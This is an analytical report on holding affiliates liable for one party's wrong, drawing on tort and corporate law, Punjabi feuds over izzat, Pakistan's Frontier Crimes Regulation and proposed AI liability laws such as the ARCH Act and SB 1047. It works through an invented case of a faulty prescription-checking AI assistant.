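# Holding Affiliates Liable for One AI Failure: Deterrence, Evasion and Retaliation

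## Sanctions on people and firms linked to a wrongdoer

When someone causes harm, courts usually make that person pay, or punish them. Some rules also penalize affiliates, meaning people or firms tied to the wrongdoer by kinship, ownership, contract or, for makers of artificial intelligence (AI) models, the descent of one model from another. A collective sanction is a penalty on a group, or on its other members, for what one member did. Such sanctions are common. *The Case Against Collective Liability* (Dillbary 2021) gives the examples of surgical teams held jointly liable for a sponge left in a patient, and of American families who lose their homes over one person's drug activity. Feuds over izzat, the honour of a person and a family in much of North India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, similarly extend enmity to relatives. Lawmakers now have to decide whether to penalize affiliates for AI failures,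 which rarely involve only one firm.

### An invented case

Company A trains a general-purpose base model and releases it for others to build on. Company B fine-tunes the model (trains it further on narrower material) and sells the result as an assistant that checks prescriptions. B's parent company, P, also owns S, which sells bookkeeping software and has had no involvement with the model. Hospital D uses B's assistant on its wards. The assistant repeatedly misses a dangerous combination of drugs, and patients suffer injuries worth $50 million in damages. B has assets of $5 million, while A, P and D each have far more.

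A and B are developers because each trained or substantially modified a model, and D is a deployer because it put one to use. The base model and everything derived from it, including other firms' products, form a model lineage. P, B and S are a corporate group. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no single entity controls the whole of a chain like this, and that the users who best understand how they will use a system may know nothing about flaws found further up the chain.

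Who should pay the patients, and should anyone lose the right to sell or use a model? The assistant cannot pay because it is not a legal person, though people blame it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of AI-related harm, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. Once they learned that the system could bear no fault, they often moved some of that blame to the victim or the user, as well as to the company that deployed it.

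*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after chatbot use. Google had no direct part in deploying the chatbot, but it remained a defendant because it had allegedly supplied the underlying technology knowing the risks. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Anat Lior says that leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that firms that host or deploy a model may also bear some responsibility when their choices contribute to the harm.

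### Four grounds for reaching an affiliate

The most familiar ground for sanctioning an affiliate is that it took part in the harm. Hilbert traces the human choices behind a model, from setting its objective through training, deployment, use and later supervision. He would set each party's share of responsibility by how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. He compares a model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose maker chooses the sides and the balance but not the number that comes up. If A's own tests had shown the base model inventing facts about medicines, A took part in the harm even if it had never heard of D. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a rule with a similar logic in European Union law, which treats a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider. Hilbert's approach covers even investors who help to set a system's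 objective, but it does not cover S, which made no choice at any stage.

An affiliate that did nothing may still have been able to prevent the harm. P could perhaps have ordered B to test the assistant on drug combinations. In November 2025 the English High Court held the mining company BHP liable for the 2015 collapse of a dam in Brazil operated by Samarco, a joint venture. According to Sidley's *English High Court Finds BHP Liable in Landmark £36 Billion Fundão Dam* (2025), the court found BHP strictly liable as a polluter and negligent under Brazilian law. BHP's control over Samarco was central to the decision. Macfarlanes' *BHP liable in landmark £36bn claim over Mariana dam mining disaster* reports that BHP had taken part in Samarco's activities and monitored its projects, and that the court concluded it exercised control in fact. A parent that merely held shares and collected dividends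 would be much harder to hold liable on this basis. There is also an economic reason to hold affiliates liable when they could have prevented harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that where several parties can each reduce a risk, any party not exposed to liability will invest too little in reducing it.

Other firms that built on A's base model may sell products that miss the same drug combination. If so, a regulator has a reason to act against those products because of their own flaw. B's failure is only evidence of that flaw, and if a test finds no such flaw, the regulator no longer has that reason to act. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's classification of group liability, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* sets out, makes a similar distinction between group members whose fault contributed to the harm and those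 whose fault did not. A rival firm selling an equally defective assistant has not injured D's patients, so it has little obvious reason to pay them, but it has a strong reason to repair or withdraw its product.

S fits none of these descriptions. It took no part in the failure and had no power over B, and its software shares nothing with the assistant. Barring S from hospital contracts because B failed would hold it liable by association alone. In *The Rationale of Punishment*, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham called this sort of punishment "mis-seated". He called it "transitive" when it passes from an offender to another person through a social connection, as when children suffer for their parents' crimes. Hannah Arendt, in *Collective Responsibility* (1987), agreed with Feinberg that people can be liable for things they have not done but cannot be guilty of them. By that distinction,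 a legislature could make S liable for B's failure, but S would not be guilty of it.

These distinctions can be harder to draw when the cause is uncertain. If nobody can tell whether the error came from the base model or the fine-tuning, charging both A and B would resemble the case of the surgical team and the sponge, since the group contains the culprit and may also contain an innocent party. Charging S is different because S is certainly not the source.

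P's case shows why it helps to keep the grounds separate. An affiliate is uninvolved if it took no part in the harmful act, even if it could have prevented it. By this definition, P and S may both be uninvolved, but only P had any means of stopping B.

### How the law moves the bill

Under vicarious liability, one party answers for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, which is typically employment. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* explains that the doctrine applies even where the defendant breached no duty and did not cause the injury. If a doctor at D carelessly signs a prescription that the assistant has passed, D owes the patient damages however well it trained the doctor. An employer chooses, instructs and can dismiss its staff, so the party held liable usually has some means of preventing the wrong, even though the rule looks like liability by association. An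 employer answers only for wrongs within the scope of the job, as Geistfeld (2024) notes in the *New York University Law Review*. Generally, nobody answers for an independent contractor unless the work is inherently dangerous, according to the University of Delaware's teaching handout *Respondeat superior*. B is A's customer, not its employee or agent, so the patients cannot readily use this doctrine to hold A liable for B's wrongs.

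Limited liability strongly protects P. Under this rule, a company's owners, including a parent company, can lose only what they invested in it. The US Supreme Court treated this as a general principle of corporate law in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a dispute over a subsidiary's pollution. A parent owes its subsidiary's debt for such harm only where a court may "pierce the corporate veil", or disregard the separation between the two companies, for instance because the parent used the subsidiary to commit fraud. The BHP judgment did not depend on veil piercing, because the court held BHP liable for its own control. S is even better protected because it owns no part of B. To hold S liable for B's debt, a court would have to disregard B's separation from P and then P's separation from S.

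The shield leaves B judgment-proof, meaning that B has too little to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what this does to a firm's conduct. Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *L* the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimises

*x* + *p(x)L*.

A risk-neutral firm whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* minimises *x* + *p(x)y* instead, because it cannot lose more than it has. It therefore takes too little care, and may also enter a business it should stay out of.

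In an invented example, extra testing costs B $1 million and cuts the chance of the drug error from 10% to 4%. The testing prevents 6% of $50 million, or $3 million, in expected injuries, so it is worth doing. But B can lose only $5 million, so testing saves it just $300,000 in expected payments, and B skips it. Shavell showed that this problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, because a firm that takes proper care pays nothing under negligence but still pays for any harm it causes under strict liability. If B had $12 million in assets, testing would save it $720,000 under strict liability, and B would still skip it. Under negligence, testing would save B its entire expected payment of $1.2 million, so B would test.

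If P were liable for the full $50 million, it would have a $3 million incentive to make B run the test. If S were liable for the same amount, it would have the same incentive but could act on it only by pleading with P.

When a liable party can't pay its share, courts can also use joint and several liability, which allows the victim to collect the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. Suppose a jury puts 20% of the fault for a $50 million loss on A, 70% on B and 10% on D, and B has only $5 million. Under proportionate liability, where each pays only its own share, the patients collect $10 million from A, $5 million from B and $5 million from D, which leaves them $30 million short. Under joint and several liability, they can collect all $50 million from A.

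The main argument for joint and several liability is that it protects victims. It makes one wrongdoer the insurer of another, as *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* puts it, so if B is insolvent, A bears the loss instead of the patients. It is less clear whether the rule also prevents more accidents. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 2000) concluded that neither rule deters better in general, because the result depends on how solvent the defendants are. Some American states compromise by imposing full liability only on a defendant with more than half of the fault, one of the variants that Nguyen and colleagues studied. In the invented case, that compromise would not help the patients, because only B has more than half of the fault and they would collect B's $5 million under either rule.

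A party that has paid more than its share can claim the excess from the others, which is called a right of contribution. If the court divides the loss by fault, A can recover $5 million from D but only $5 million of the $35 million that B owes, so A bears $40 million although its share is $10 million. Some laws divide the loss equally instead. Under Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)*, each of three defendants has a *pro rata* share of one third. D would then owe about $16.7 million, more than three times its share by fault, and A would bear about $28.3 million. Nguyen and colleagues observe that developers and deployers can agree on a different split by contract. A and B could have done this, but if B had promised to cover A's losses, A could recover no more than B's assets.

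A is liable because it took part, and no innocent firm has had to pay under the rules here. But most of what A pays is B's share, which A has to cover because it happened to have enough money and B did not.

### What the sanction is for

Money from S would compensate the patients just as well as money from B. But making S pay would deter very little, because S cannot change what B does, and it would leave the assistant running in every other hospital that had bought it. It also would not be retribution, the punishment a wrongdoer deserves, because S did no wrong. Compensating victims, deterring future harm, removing a danger and exacting retribution are separate aims, and a rule can serve one while failing the rest.

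A parent company can be the right party to pay for damage without deserving punishment, and the rulings in the Brazilian dam case fit this distinction. BHP is liable for compensation in the English civil claim. In the Brazilian criminal case, Fonseca (2026) reported in *Samarco Convicted on Appeal Over the Mariana Dam Collapse* that an appeals court convicted Samarco and three former managers in 2026, while BHP and its fellow mining company Vale remained acquitted.

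The main reason to withdraw a model is to remove a danger. The model has no money or career to lose, so the burden falls on its developer, which loses sales, and on its users. Pharmacists at D, and at hospitals where the assistant had never erred, would go back to checking prescriptions by hand. If the assistant caught more mistakes than it missed, some patients would be harmed without it. Withdrawing A's base model would impose the same loss on every product in the lineage, including the sound ones. Bentham thought punishment would inevitably hurt some third parties, because almost everyone punished has dependents, and a state that refused to punish for that reason could punish nobody. Hospitals depend on B's assistant in a similar way. Hilbert notes that the public institutes that evaluate AI models in the United States and Britain currently have no power to order a recall.

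### Counting the harm

Bentham's rule was that a state may make the innocent suffer only where sparing them would cause more harm overall. Where the guilty party can bear a sufficient penalty, he thought punishing anyone else was "so much evil expended in waste". This rule gives a workable test for sanctions on affiliates, which is whether they reduce total harm after counting evasion, retaliation and losses to uninvolved affiliates. People who think penalising the innocent is wrong in itself will want more than that, and a rule that passes the test may still be unjust to S.

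Dillbary and Miceli (2023), in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, built an economic model in which the enforcer chooses how many people to punish and how severely. If fines cost nothing to impose and the enforcer ignores the harm to innocent people, the best policy for deterrence is to spend nothing on finding the culprit and to fine either a random suspect or everyone. When fines are limited by what people can afford to pay, punishing a group becomes even more attractive, because it eases the judgment-proof problem. Dillbary and Miceli offer this as an explanation of why enforcers punish groups so readily, not as a recommendation. They found that enforcers commonly discount or ignore what the innocent members lose.

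Suppose a law bars S from hospital contracts for a year whenever B's assistant causes serious harm, and P supervises B a little better to protect S. The chance of the drug error falls from 10% to 9%, which saves $500,000 in expected injuries. The ban costs S and its customers $4 million each time it applies, or $360,000 on average, so the law has a net benefit of $140,000 before the cost of the extra supervision. But P could instead pay lawyers $200,000 to move S out of the group. P would then have no reason to supervise B for S's sake, the risk would return to 10%, and the law would have cost $200,000 without preventing any harm. P might also respond to the ban by withholding records that investigators need to find the same error in other products built on A's model.

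## How enmity spreads to relatives in feuds over izzat

In a feud, the injured family, rather than a court, decides which of an offender's relatives must answer for what he did, and it may choose a brother who took no part. People often explain such enmities in terms of izzat, but the word covers far more than feuding. It appears in the motto of the Indian army's artillery regiment, and in 2009 India's railways minister named a cheap monthly pass for poor travellers Izzat. The behaviour that izzat requires also varies between places and families.

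### A reputation held in common

In *Power and Patronage in Pakistan* (2002), Lyon found that members of a household in Bhalot, a village in Pakistani Punjab, share standing as well as goods. One member's izzat raises or lowers that of the others and also affects related households, so relatives have a reason not to undermine one another in front of outsiders. Children learn early to see people as members of kin categories. In one landowning group, small children call most of the family's older men *baba*, a word for father. Among adults, a relation between two people is also a relation between their groups, so a man who insults a neighbour can easily insult the neighbour's brothers too.

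It is hard to say exactly who belongs to a family. When Lyon asked a villager whether a departing visitor was a relative, the man said yes, then no, then that he didn't really know. This leaves some doubt about whom a quarrel will draw in.

Pettigrew's *Robber Noblemen* (1975) describes similar values among the Jats, the landowning Sikhs of Indian Punjab, whose politics centred on the honour and reputation of the extended family rather than ritual purity. Inayatullah, who came from one of the villages he studied, wrote in *Caste, Patti and Faction in the Life of a Punjab Village* that a successful family was one powerful enough to help its friends and awe its enemies, and that people thought little of a man who had no enemies.

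Izzat requires a man to return help and respond to injury. If he fails to help those who once helped him, he loses standing. If someone threatens him, he must at least threaten back, or others will think him weak. Together these duties spread a quarrel, because each side calls on people who are obliged to help it, and those people then acquire enemies of their own.

Most quarrels do not go that way. Villagers in Lyon's study took disputes over land, a child's custody and kidnapped animals to local arbitration, although he concluded that it tended to defer conflicts more than resolve them. Outsiders have also long treated violence or backwardness as part of a people's character. Mooney, in *The Yeoman Jats of Punjab*, argues that British colonial experts helped construct an image of the Jats as people from an earlier age.

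### An elopement and thirty years of killings

Das and Bajwa (1994), in *Community and violence in contemporary Punjab*, follow one feud among Jat Sikhs from its beginning. They call it a vendetta and do not discuss izzat by name, but the woman at its centre told them there were honourable ways to pursue violence. Their account of the feud comes from a friend of one of the main accused, and other versions exist.

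The feud began in 1952 or 1953, when Joginder Kaur left her husband, Mihan Singh, for two brothers, Amar and Pyara Singh. All three men belonged to the same *biradari*, a group of families with a common ancestor in the male line. The police found her and the brothers on a relative's farm and arrested the brothers and the relative. In court, Joginder Kaur said that she had gone willingly and had married Pyara. Mihan had brought relatives to the courthouse, ready to kill the lovers, but the other side had brought more. He withdrew and swore vengeance, but never had the means to take it.

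A second quarrel began that same night. Amar and Pyara were drinking with two other brothers, Charan and Swaran Singh, when a distant cousin of Charan's shot him dead. Pyara was due to testify against the gunman but took a bribe and withdrew his statement. Swaran then counted both Pyara and Amar as enemies, although in this account Amar had taken no bribe.

In 1960 Swaran, his cousin Harbhajan and a hired killer whom Swaran had befriended shot Pyara. A court acquitted them for lack of witnesses, and the duty of revenge passed to Amar. Six years later Amar and his friends dressed as policemen, staged a raid, "arrested" Swaran and two of his brothers, and shot all three. Nothing in the account suggests that the two brothers had taken part in the feud. The courts acquitted Amar as well, so Harbhajan took on the duty of avenging the dead men.

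In 1970 Harbhajan's group killed Amar and five of his supporters, attacking them with grenades while Amar was a guest at a wedding. Mohinder Singh Azad, a smuggler who had become Amar's friend, killed one of Harbhajan's men in return. In 1975 Harbhajan, by then in custody, was at the courthouse in Jalandhar to ask for leave to attend his brother's wedding. Azad and his associates, disguised as musicians, opened fire in the courtyard, killing six people and injuring six others. The victims included a constable and a street hawker. A judge later noted that twelve people had died in the feud before that day.

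The feud ended with most of the leading men dead or in prison, not through a council or payment. One of Azad's gunmen, released in 1983, decided to live peacefully and married Joginder Kaur.

Kinship only partly explains how enmity spread. Das and Bajwa found no genealogical pattern in who sided with whom. Men often became allies by swearing friendship until death or by mixing their blood, so a man could become a target through his choice of friends. Each death also passed the duty of revenge to someone new, so killing one side's leader never settled the feud. The account describes no relative restraining a killer or giving one up.

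After the courthouse attack, the police also went after people by association, charging many men who had some link to the old enmity. The High Court found that the police had used the occasion to prosecute as many dangerous people as possible. It acquitted eight men who had appealed, reasoning that a motive shared by a whole group made it hard to establish what any one member had done.

This feud was unusually long and violent, and it is weak evidence of how often feuds occur. Das and Bajwa had detailed records of 75 homicide cases, 38 involving Jat Sikhs and 37 involving other castes. Thirty of the Jat Sikh cases were about land. Homicide records leave out the quarrels that families settled before anyone died.

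### Settlement by payment, and by handing over a girl

Where families do settle, the offender's relatives may pay. Posner (1980) argues in *Theory of Primitive Society* that compensation tends to replace revenge as people grow richer. Society loses less when property moves between families than when revenge destroys a life. At first the injured family may refuse compensation and retaliate, but later custom obliges it to accept. Custom also fixes the amount, for example at forty head of cattle for the death of a free man, so two large families don't have to bargain. But the system works only if people own more than they need to survive. In some societies, an offender who could not pay gave a child instead.

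In parts of Pakistan, families still settle some disputes in a similar way. Under the custom known as *vani* in Punjab and *swara* among Pashtuns, the offender's family gives a girl to the injured family, in marriage or servitude, often to end a dispute over a murder. A *jirga*, or council of elders, usually decides. Some people say the girl's clan can avoid this by paying money. In 2008, the handover of 15 girls aged between three and ten ended a feud in Balochistan that had started over a dead dog and killed 19 people. In another case, in 2012, elders handed over 13 girls, the youngest aged four, for a killing they blamed on a man nobody could find.

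A settlement like this may prevent the next murder, which benefits both families. But it harms a child who took no part and who, like S in the invented case, had no power over the offender, while the killer may go free. Fathers might restrain their sons to protect their daughters, but that is a weak safeguard when the men who decide on the sanction do not bear it. Many of the girls suffer abuse in the homes of their families' enemies. Pakistan outlawed the practice in 2005 and legislated against it again in 2011, but it continues. In 2020 a relative of one accused boy went to the police and stopped a jirga from giving away the boy's 13-year-old sister.

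### Why relatives might give up an offender

Posner's account of kin liability starts from a society with no state. Without police, fear of retaliation is the main deterrent to killing, and a single potential avenger may not frighten a killer as much as a large family would, or even much at all. But the killer has a family too, and if the avengers may kill any of its members, all of them have a reason to control him. They can press him to accept arbitration and threaten to desert him if he refuses. They may even kill him themselves or turn him in. Threatening the whole family could therefore make the killer himself more likely to suffer.

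Posner thinks other features of such societies helped. People lived close together with little privacy, so relatives could easily watch one another. Because the whole family was liable for a debt, custom could set compensation above what one person could afford, which eased the judgment-proof problem. Where families counted descent only through men, each person belonged to a single group, so if a man killed his wife's cousin, everyone knew who owed compensation and who was owed it. The groups were less distinct in the Punjab feud, since the husband and his wife's lovers belonged to the same biradari.

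The weak point in this argument is the claim that relatives would surrender one of their own. They may prefer to protect him, because he is useful to them and giving him up is a loss. The anthropologist Robert Lowie, quoted in *The Rise and Fall of Communal Liability in Ancient Law* (Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci, 2003), observed in 1920 that an offender's group shields him while the victim's group backs the claim for payment or revenge. Posner also drew mainly on studies of stateless peoples in Africa and elsewhere. His theory cannot be applied directly to Punjab in the 1950s, which had police and courts that the feuding families also used against each other.

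Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci set out to explain why kin liability faded. Suppose a clan has *n* members who share its wealth equally. It starts with wealth *k*, gains *w(e)* from a member's effort *e*, and loses *c* when that member's wrongs against outsiders bring retaliation or a demand for payment. Each member then has

*y* = [*k* + *w(e)* − *c*] / *n*

to live on. Effort includes ordinary work as well as defending the clan and keeping other members out of trouble. The wrongdoer enjoys the whole benefit of a wrong but bears only 1/*n* of its cost to the clan. Likewise, a member who makes an effort bears all of the trouble and receives 1/*n* of the gain. As *n* grows, members commit more wrongs and do less to prevent them.

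In an invented example, a killing costs the clan forty cattle and is worth seven to the killer. In a clan of four, his share of the cost is ten cattle, so he loses by killing. In a clan of ten, his share is only four, so he gains. A brother who could prevent the killing at a cost to himself of seven cattle would do so in the smaller clan, where it saves him ten, but not in the larger one, where it saves him four.

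Greater wealth has a similar effect in the model, because losing four cattle matters less to someone who has many. As groups grew larger and richer, shared liability therefore controlled their members less well, and societies moved towards punishing individuals. The growth of states that could punish offenders also contributed to this change. Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci add that clans could keep shared liability effective for a time through close living and a chief's authority. They attribute to Posner the simpler explanation that individuals eventually became rich enough to pay for their own wrongs.

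The model fits compensation better than feuding. It spreads the penalty evenly, but when avengers kill a brother, he loses everything and his cousins may lose nothing. In the model, a penalty follows every wrong, however strong the offender's side is, whereas Mihan Singh gave up because he was outnumbered. The penalty also ends the matter in the model, but in the Punjab feud each killing was the reason for another.

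*Compensation and the Social Structure of Misfortune* describes the modern growth of organisational liability as a return to the pattern before kinship declined. The similarity is limited, though, because people cannot leave their families as easily as P could move S out of its corporate group.

### When the state punished the tribe

In north-western Pakistan, the state itself held relatives liable under the Frontier Crimes Regulation. British officials first issued the law in 1872, according to *Ruling the Rimlands*, and gave it its lasting form in 1901. Pakistan kept it at independence. After the constitution of 1956, the law stopped applying in other districts, as Ali recounts in *Tribal Reforms in Pakistan* (2019), and it eventually remained in force only in the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, along the border with Afghanistan.

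Most people in these areas are Pashtuns, and their code of conduct, Pashtunwali, differs from Punjabi izzat. Anthropologists have treated rivalry between male-line cousins and the protection of women's honour as central to Pashtunwali. Lyon thinks the two codes share the same principles, including hospitality, refuge and blood revenge, but differ in how people express them and what other ways they have to satisfy them. He also argues that writing about Pashtuns has made them seem more violent than they are, since they mostly avoid blood feuds. The Regulation was a government's law, so its use of collective punishment is not evidence of what Pashtuns would have chosen.

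Under section 21 of the Frontier Crimes Regulations, officials who could not arrest an accused person could act against his sub-section of the tribe, his section, or any other section. The Express Tribune's *Living in the shadow of the Frontier Crimes Regulations* explains that the official in charge, the political agent, was investigator, prosecutor and judge, and that the higher courts had no jurisdiction. Dawn's *FATA* adds that the government could punish tribal chiefs who failed to hand over suspects, even without specifying an offence. Other sections of the regulations allowed fines on a whole family or tribe.

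Officials used these powers against people and property. After eight government employees and guards went missing in South Waziristan, the administration arrested 60 people and sealed their properties, according to *Human rights violations in Fata*, a reader's letter in The Express Tribune. CRSS's *‘Collective Punishment’ In Pakistan’s Tribal Areas* reports that a political agent in the same district ordered the demolition of a two-storey market after an army major died. At a meeting described in Shah (2010), *Whither Frontier Crimes Regulation*, officials also promised to help displaced Mehsud tribesmen return home if the tribesmen guaranteed that they would abide by the clause on collective responsibility.

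The case for the Regulation rested largely on cost and custom. Britain had little to gain from building courts and police stations in a poor and mountainous borderland, so it paid tribal leaders to keep order and left disputes to jirgas. Officials presented this as ruling the tribes by their own traditions. Malik, Mirza and Rehman (2023) accept in *Frontier rule and conflict* that such an arrangement can keep the peace for long periods. Posner's reasoning also seems to support the arrangement, since a tribe can find a fugitive in its own hills more easily than an outsider can.

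But Posner's argument depends on the absence of a state, and here a state existed that could have provided courts. *FATA under FCR* argues that the territory was never ungovernable and that Pakistan chose to govern it through local proxies. Human rights activists and senior judges also criticised the law, and UNDP's *The Debate on FATA mainstreaming* pointed out that the area's members of parliament could legislate for everyone except their own voters. In the South Waziristan cases, people who had not been convicted of anything suffered heavy losses. The cases do not show whether the pressure produced the missing employees or the major's killers, so they cannot settle whether collective punishment achieved its aim.

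In 2011 the government narrowed the rule so that officials could arrest only an offender's close male relatives, IPS reported, and had to spare women, children under 16 and people over 65. Fewer people were at risk, but officials could still arrest relatives who had done nothing wrong. The change also did not end the destruction of homes. In 2017 a reporter for the Pulitzer Center photographed Shah Khan Kukikhel standing on the rubble of his brother's house near Jamrud, after the authorities had punished the family collectively.

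LSE's *Pakistan's Pashtun Spring faces off against a colonial era law* (2018) recounts how pressure for repeal grew early that year, when police in Karachi killed a young Pashtun shopkeeper, Naqeebullah Mehsud, and thousands marched in Islamabad for equal rights. Pakistan abolished the Regulation later in 2018 and merged the tribal areas with the neighbouring province. Residents gained constitutional rights and access to ordinary courts, but Crisis Group warned that women in particular were still far from able to use them fully. Malik and colleagues found that attacks on the state had risen more sharply after 2001 where the Regulation applied than just across its boundary, though they attribute this to the whole system of rule without courts and not to collective punishment alone.

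## How AI bills and laws reach related models, companies and users

The Frontier Crimes Regulations allowed officials to punish a suspect's relatives without showing that they had helped him or could have stopped him. Recent proposals to hold AI firms liable for one another's failures are mostly narrower. They extend from a harmful model to the models it was derived from, from a company to the parent that runs it, or from a product to the firms that sell and use it, and they usually take into account what each party contributed to the harm.

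Many of the texts discussed in this section are not law. The European Union's AI Act is in force, and Colorado has passed a statute that takes effect in January 2027. The others began as bills, templates for bills or expert advice, and California's governor vetoed the best known of them.

### Models and their ancestors

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, in July 2026 as a template bill that American states could adopt. The bill would make developers of highly capable models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries over a twelve-month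 period can count toward these thresholds, even across several models from one developer.

Suppose the $50 million of injuries in the invented case fell on 500 patients at $100,000 each, the minimum that counts. The patients could sue the firms in the "chain of development". These are the developers whose actions or failures to act, at any stage from designing the model or a predecessor to releasing it, contributed to the capabilities or the deployment behind the harm. The chain includes the developer of a base model from which someone else made the harmful one, whether by fine-tuning or by distillation (training a new model on an older one's outputs). It also includes any developer that materially improved the model or released its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

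The developer of an earlier model is excluded if its contribution was so remote, in time or function, that no reasonable judge or jury could call it a "proximate cause", meaning a cause close enough to the harm to justify liability. Suppose A had built its base model on an earlier one from Company Z. Z could argue that its model had nothing to do with the missed drug combination. The patients could reply that Z's model supplied the general ability to read a prescription, which contributed to the capabilities of every later model in the chain. The definition is broad enough to support either argument, so a court would have to decide whether Z's contribution was a proximate cause.

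If Z stayed in the chain, it would be jointly and severally liable with A. If a court assigned 75% of the responsibility to A and 25% to Z, the patients could collect all $50 million from Z, which could then claim $37.5 million from A. In dividing the loss, the court would consider how much each developer's work on the model's capabilities caused the harm, how much the developer contributed to the way the model was deployed, and how close its actions were to the harm in time and function. The developer of an ancestor model would therefore usually bear a smaller share than the firm that released the latest model, provided that firm could pay.

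B would not be liable under the ARCH Act, because only a "frontier AI developer" can be in the chain. To be one, a firm must have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, and B only fine-tuned a model. (The template puts the number in brackets so that each state can choose its own.) If Z were not involved, A would owe the whole $50 million under the Act and could not use it to claim a share from B, even if B's fine-tuning had introduced the error. The patients could still sue B under ordinary law, but B has only $5 million. The template would also void any contract in which B had promised to cover A's liability. The Future of Life Institute justifies this by arguing that frontier developers routinely use such contracts to push liability onto customers who have little ability to test the underlying model.

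A could also argue that B's assistant is not a frontier model, because it only checks prescriptions and the definition excludes models designed and deployed only for a single, well-defined task in a constrained setting. But this argument would protect A much less if A had published its weights. Under a separate clause, a developer that releases weights is strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any use of them, or from any model that others derive from them, for five years after the release. Victims then have six years from discovering an injury to sue, so A could face a lawsuit eleven years after the release or even later.

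This clause applies to a "high-capability AI model", a term the template never defines. It is also unclear whether liability stops after five years, because the chain of development already includes firms that released weights, and the general rule for the chain has no such limit.

The ARCH Act covers the models that a failed model was built on, but not other models built on the same base. A firm that built a rival prescription checker on A's model would not be in the chain, even if its product had the same flaw.

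The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would instead have imposed duties that applied before any harm occurred. Both houses passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how risky their uses were.

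SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, and to each "covered model derivative". A derivative was an unmodified copy, a copy combined with other software, or a copy changed without much further training. The original developer had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure. It also had to take reasonable care to give derivatives safeguards and to ensure that each one's actions could be traced to that derivative. A firm that spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning became the developer of a new covered model, with its own duties.

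A would therefore have had to consider in advance what firms like B might do with its model. It would not have had to shut down B's copy, because the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled. That limit was sensible, since nobody can recall weights that are already on someone else's computers. The $50 million of injuries in the invented case would also have been far below the bill's damage threshold.

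Read literally, the final text covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. The drafters presumably did not intend to leave out cheaper fine-tuning. On the literal reading, B's assistant would have been a derivative only because it combined A's model with other software.

### Parents and sister companies

The ARCH Act does not apply to P or S as long as B falls below the training threshold. Suppose B had trained its own frontier model. Its parent P would then count as a developer if it controlled B through "day-to-day managerial authority" over how B built, tested or released its models. Lenders, licensors and passive investors would not count, nor would a single board member without that authority. P would meet the test if its managers decided when the assistant was ready for release, but not if it merely appointed B's directors and collected dividends.

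P would also have to be in the chain of development, so its own act or omission must have contributed to the harm. Cutting the budget for drug-combination tests would probably be enough. This resembles the reasoning in the Brazilian dam case, in which BHP was liable because of what it controlled and not simply because it owned shares. S would not be liable because it meets neither requirement. P controls S, but not through authority over AI models, and S contributed nothing to the harm.

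A parent can have the power to prevent harm without meeting this test. P could order B to run more tests without managing B from day to day. A parent that takes little interest in safety would therefore be better protected than one that supervises it closely. If P stayed out of B's daily management, the patients could again collect only B's $5 million under this law.

Section 22606(c)(2) of SB 1047 required a court to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, as far as the law allowed, if two conditions were met. The affiliates must have taken steps, when setting up their corporate structure, "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability", and that structure must have stood in the way of recovering penalties or damages, or of a court order. This goes further than the ARCH Act in one respect, because a parent could be liable without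 managing day-to-day operations. But the rule required an intent to limit or avoid liability, so a group that had kept its AI business in a small subsidiary for ordinary tax or management reasons would have had a good defence.

If B had been a developer under the bill, and P had deliberately left it with only $5 million in order to protect the rest of the group, P would have been an obvious target. S might have been one too, because the text referred to "the affiliated entities" together and didn't make clear whether each of them had to have helped design the structure. If that wasn't required, S could have had to pay because of P's planning. Among the bills and laws here, this clause comes closest to making S liable for B's failure.

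The bill's civil penalties, by contrast, did not depend on the group's wealth. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, they could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, separate from any damages.

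### Whose turnover sets a European fine?

In the EU, a group's size may affect a fine even when no other company in the group has done wrong. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as A's, and for the systems that firms build with them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models (roughly what this report calls developers) and, in serious cases, to request that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *Article 101* (2026) caps the fine at 3% of a provider's "annual total worldwide turnover" or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

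It is not clear whether this means the provider's own turnover or that of its whole group. If a provider with a turnover of €100 million belongs to a group with a turnover of €50 billion, three per cent of the provider's turnover is €3 million, so the ceiling would be €15 million. Three per cent of the group's turnover is €1.5 billion, a hundred times that ceiling.

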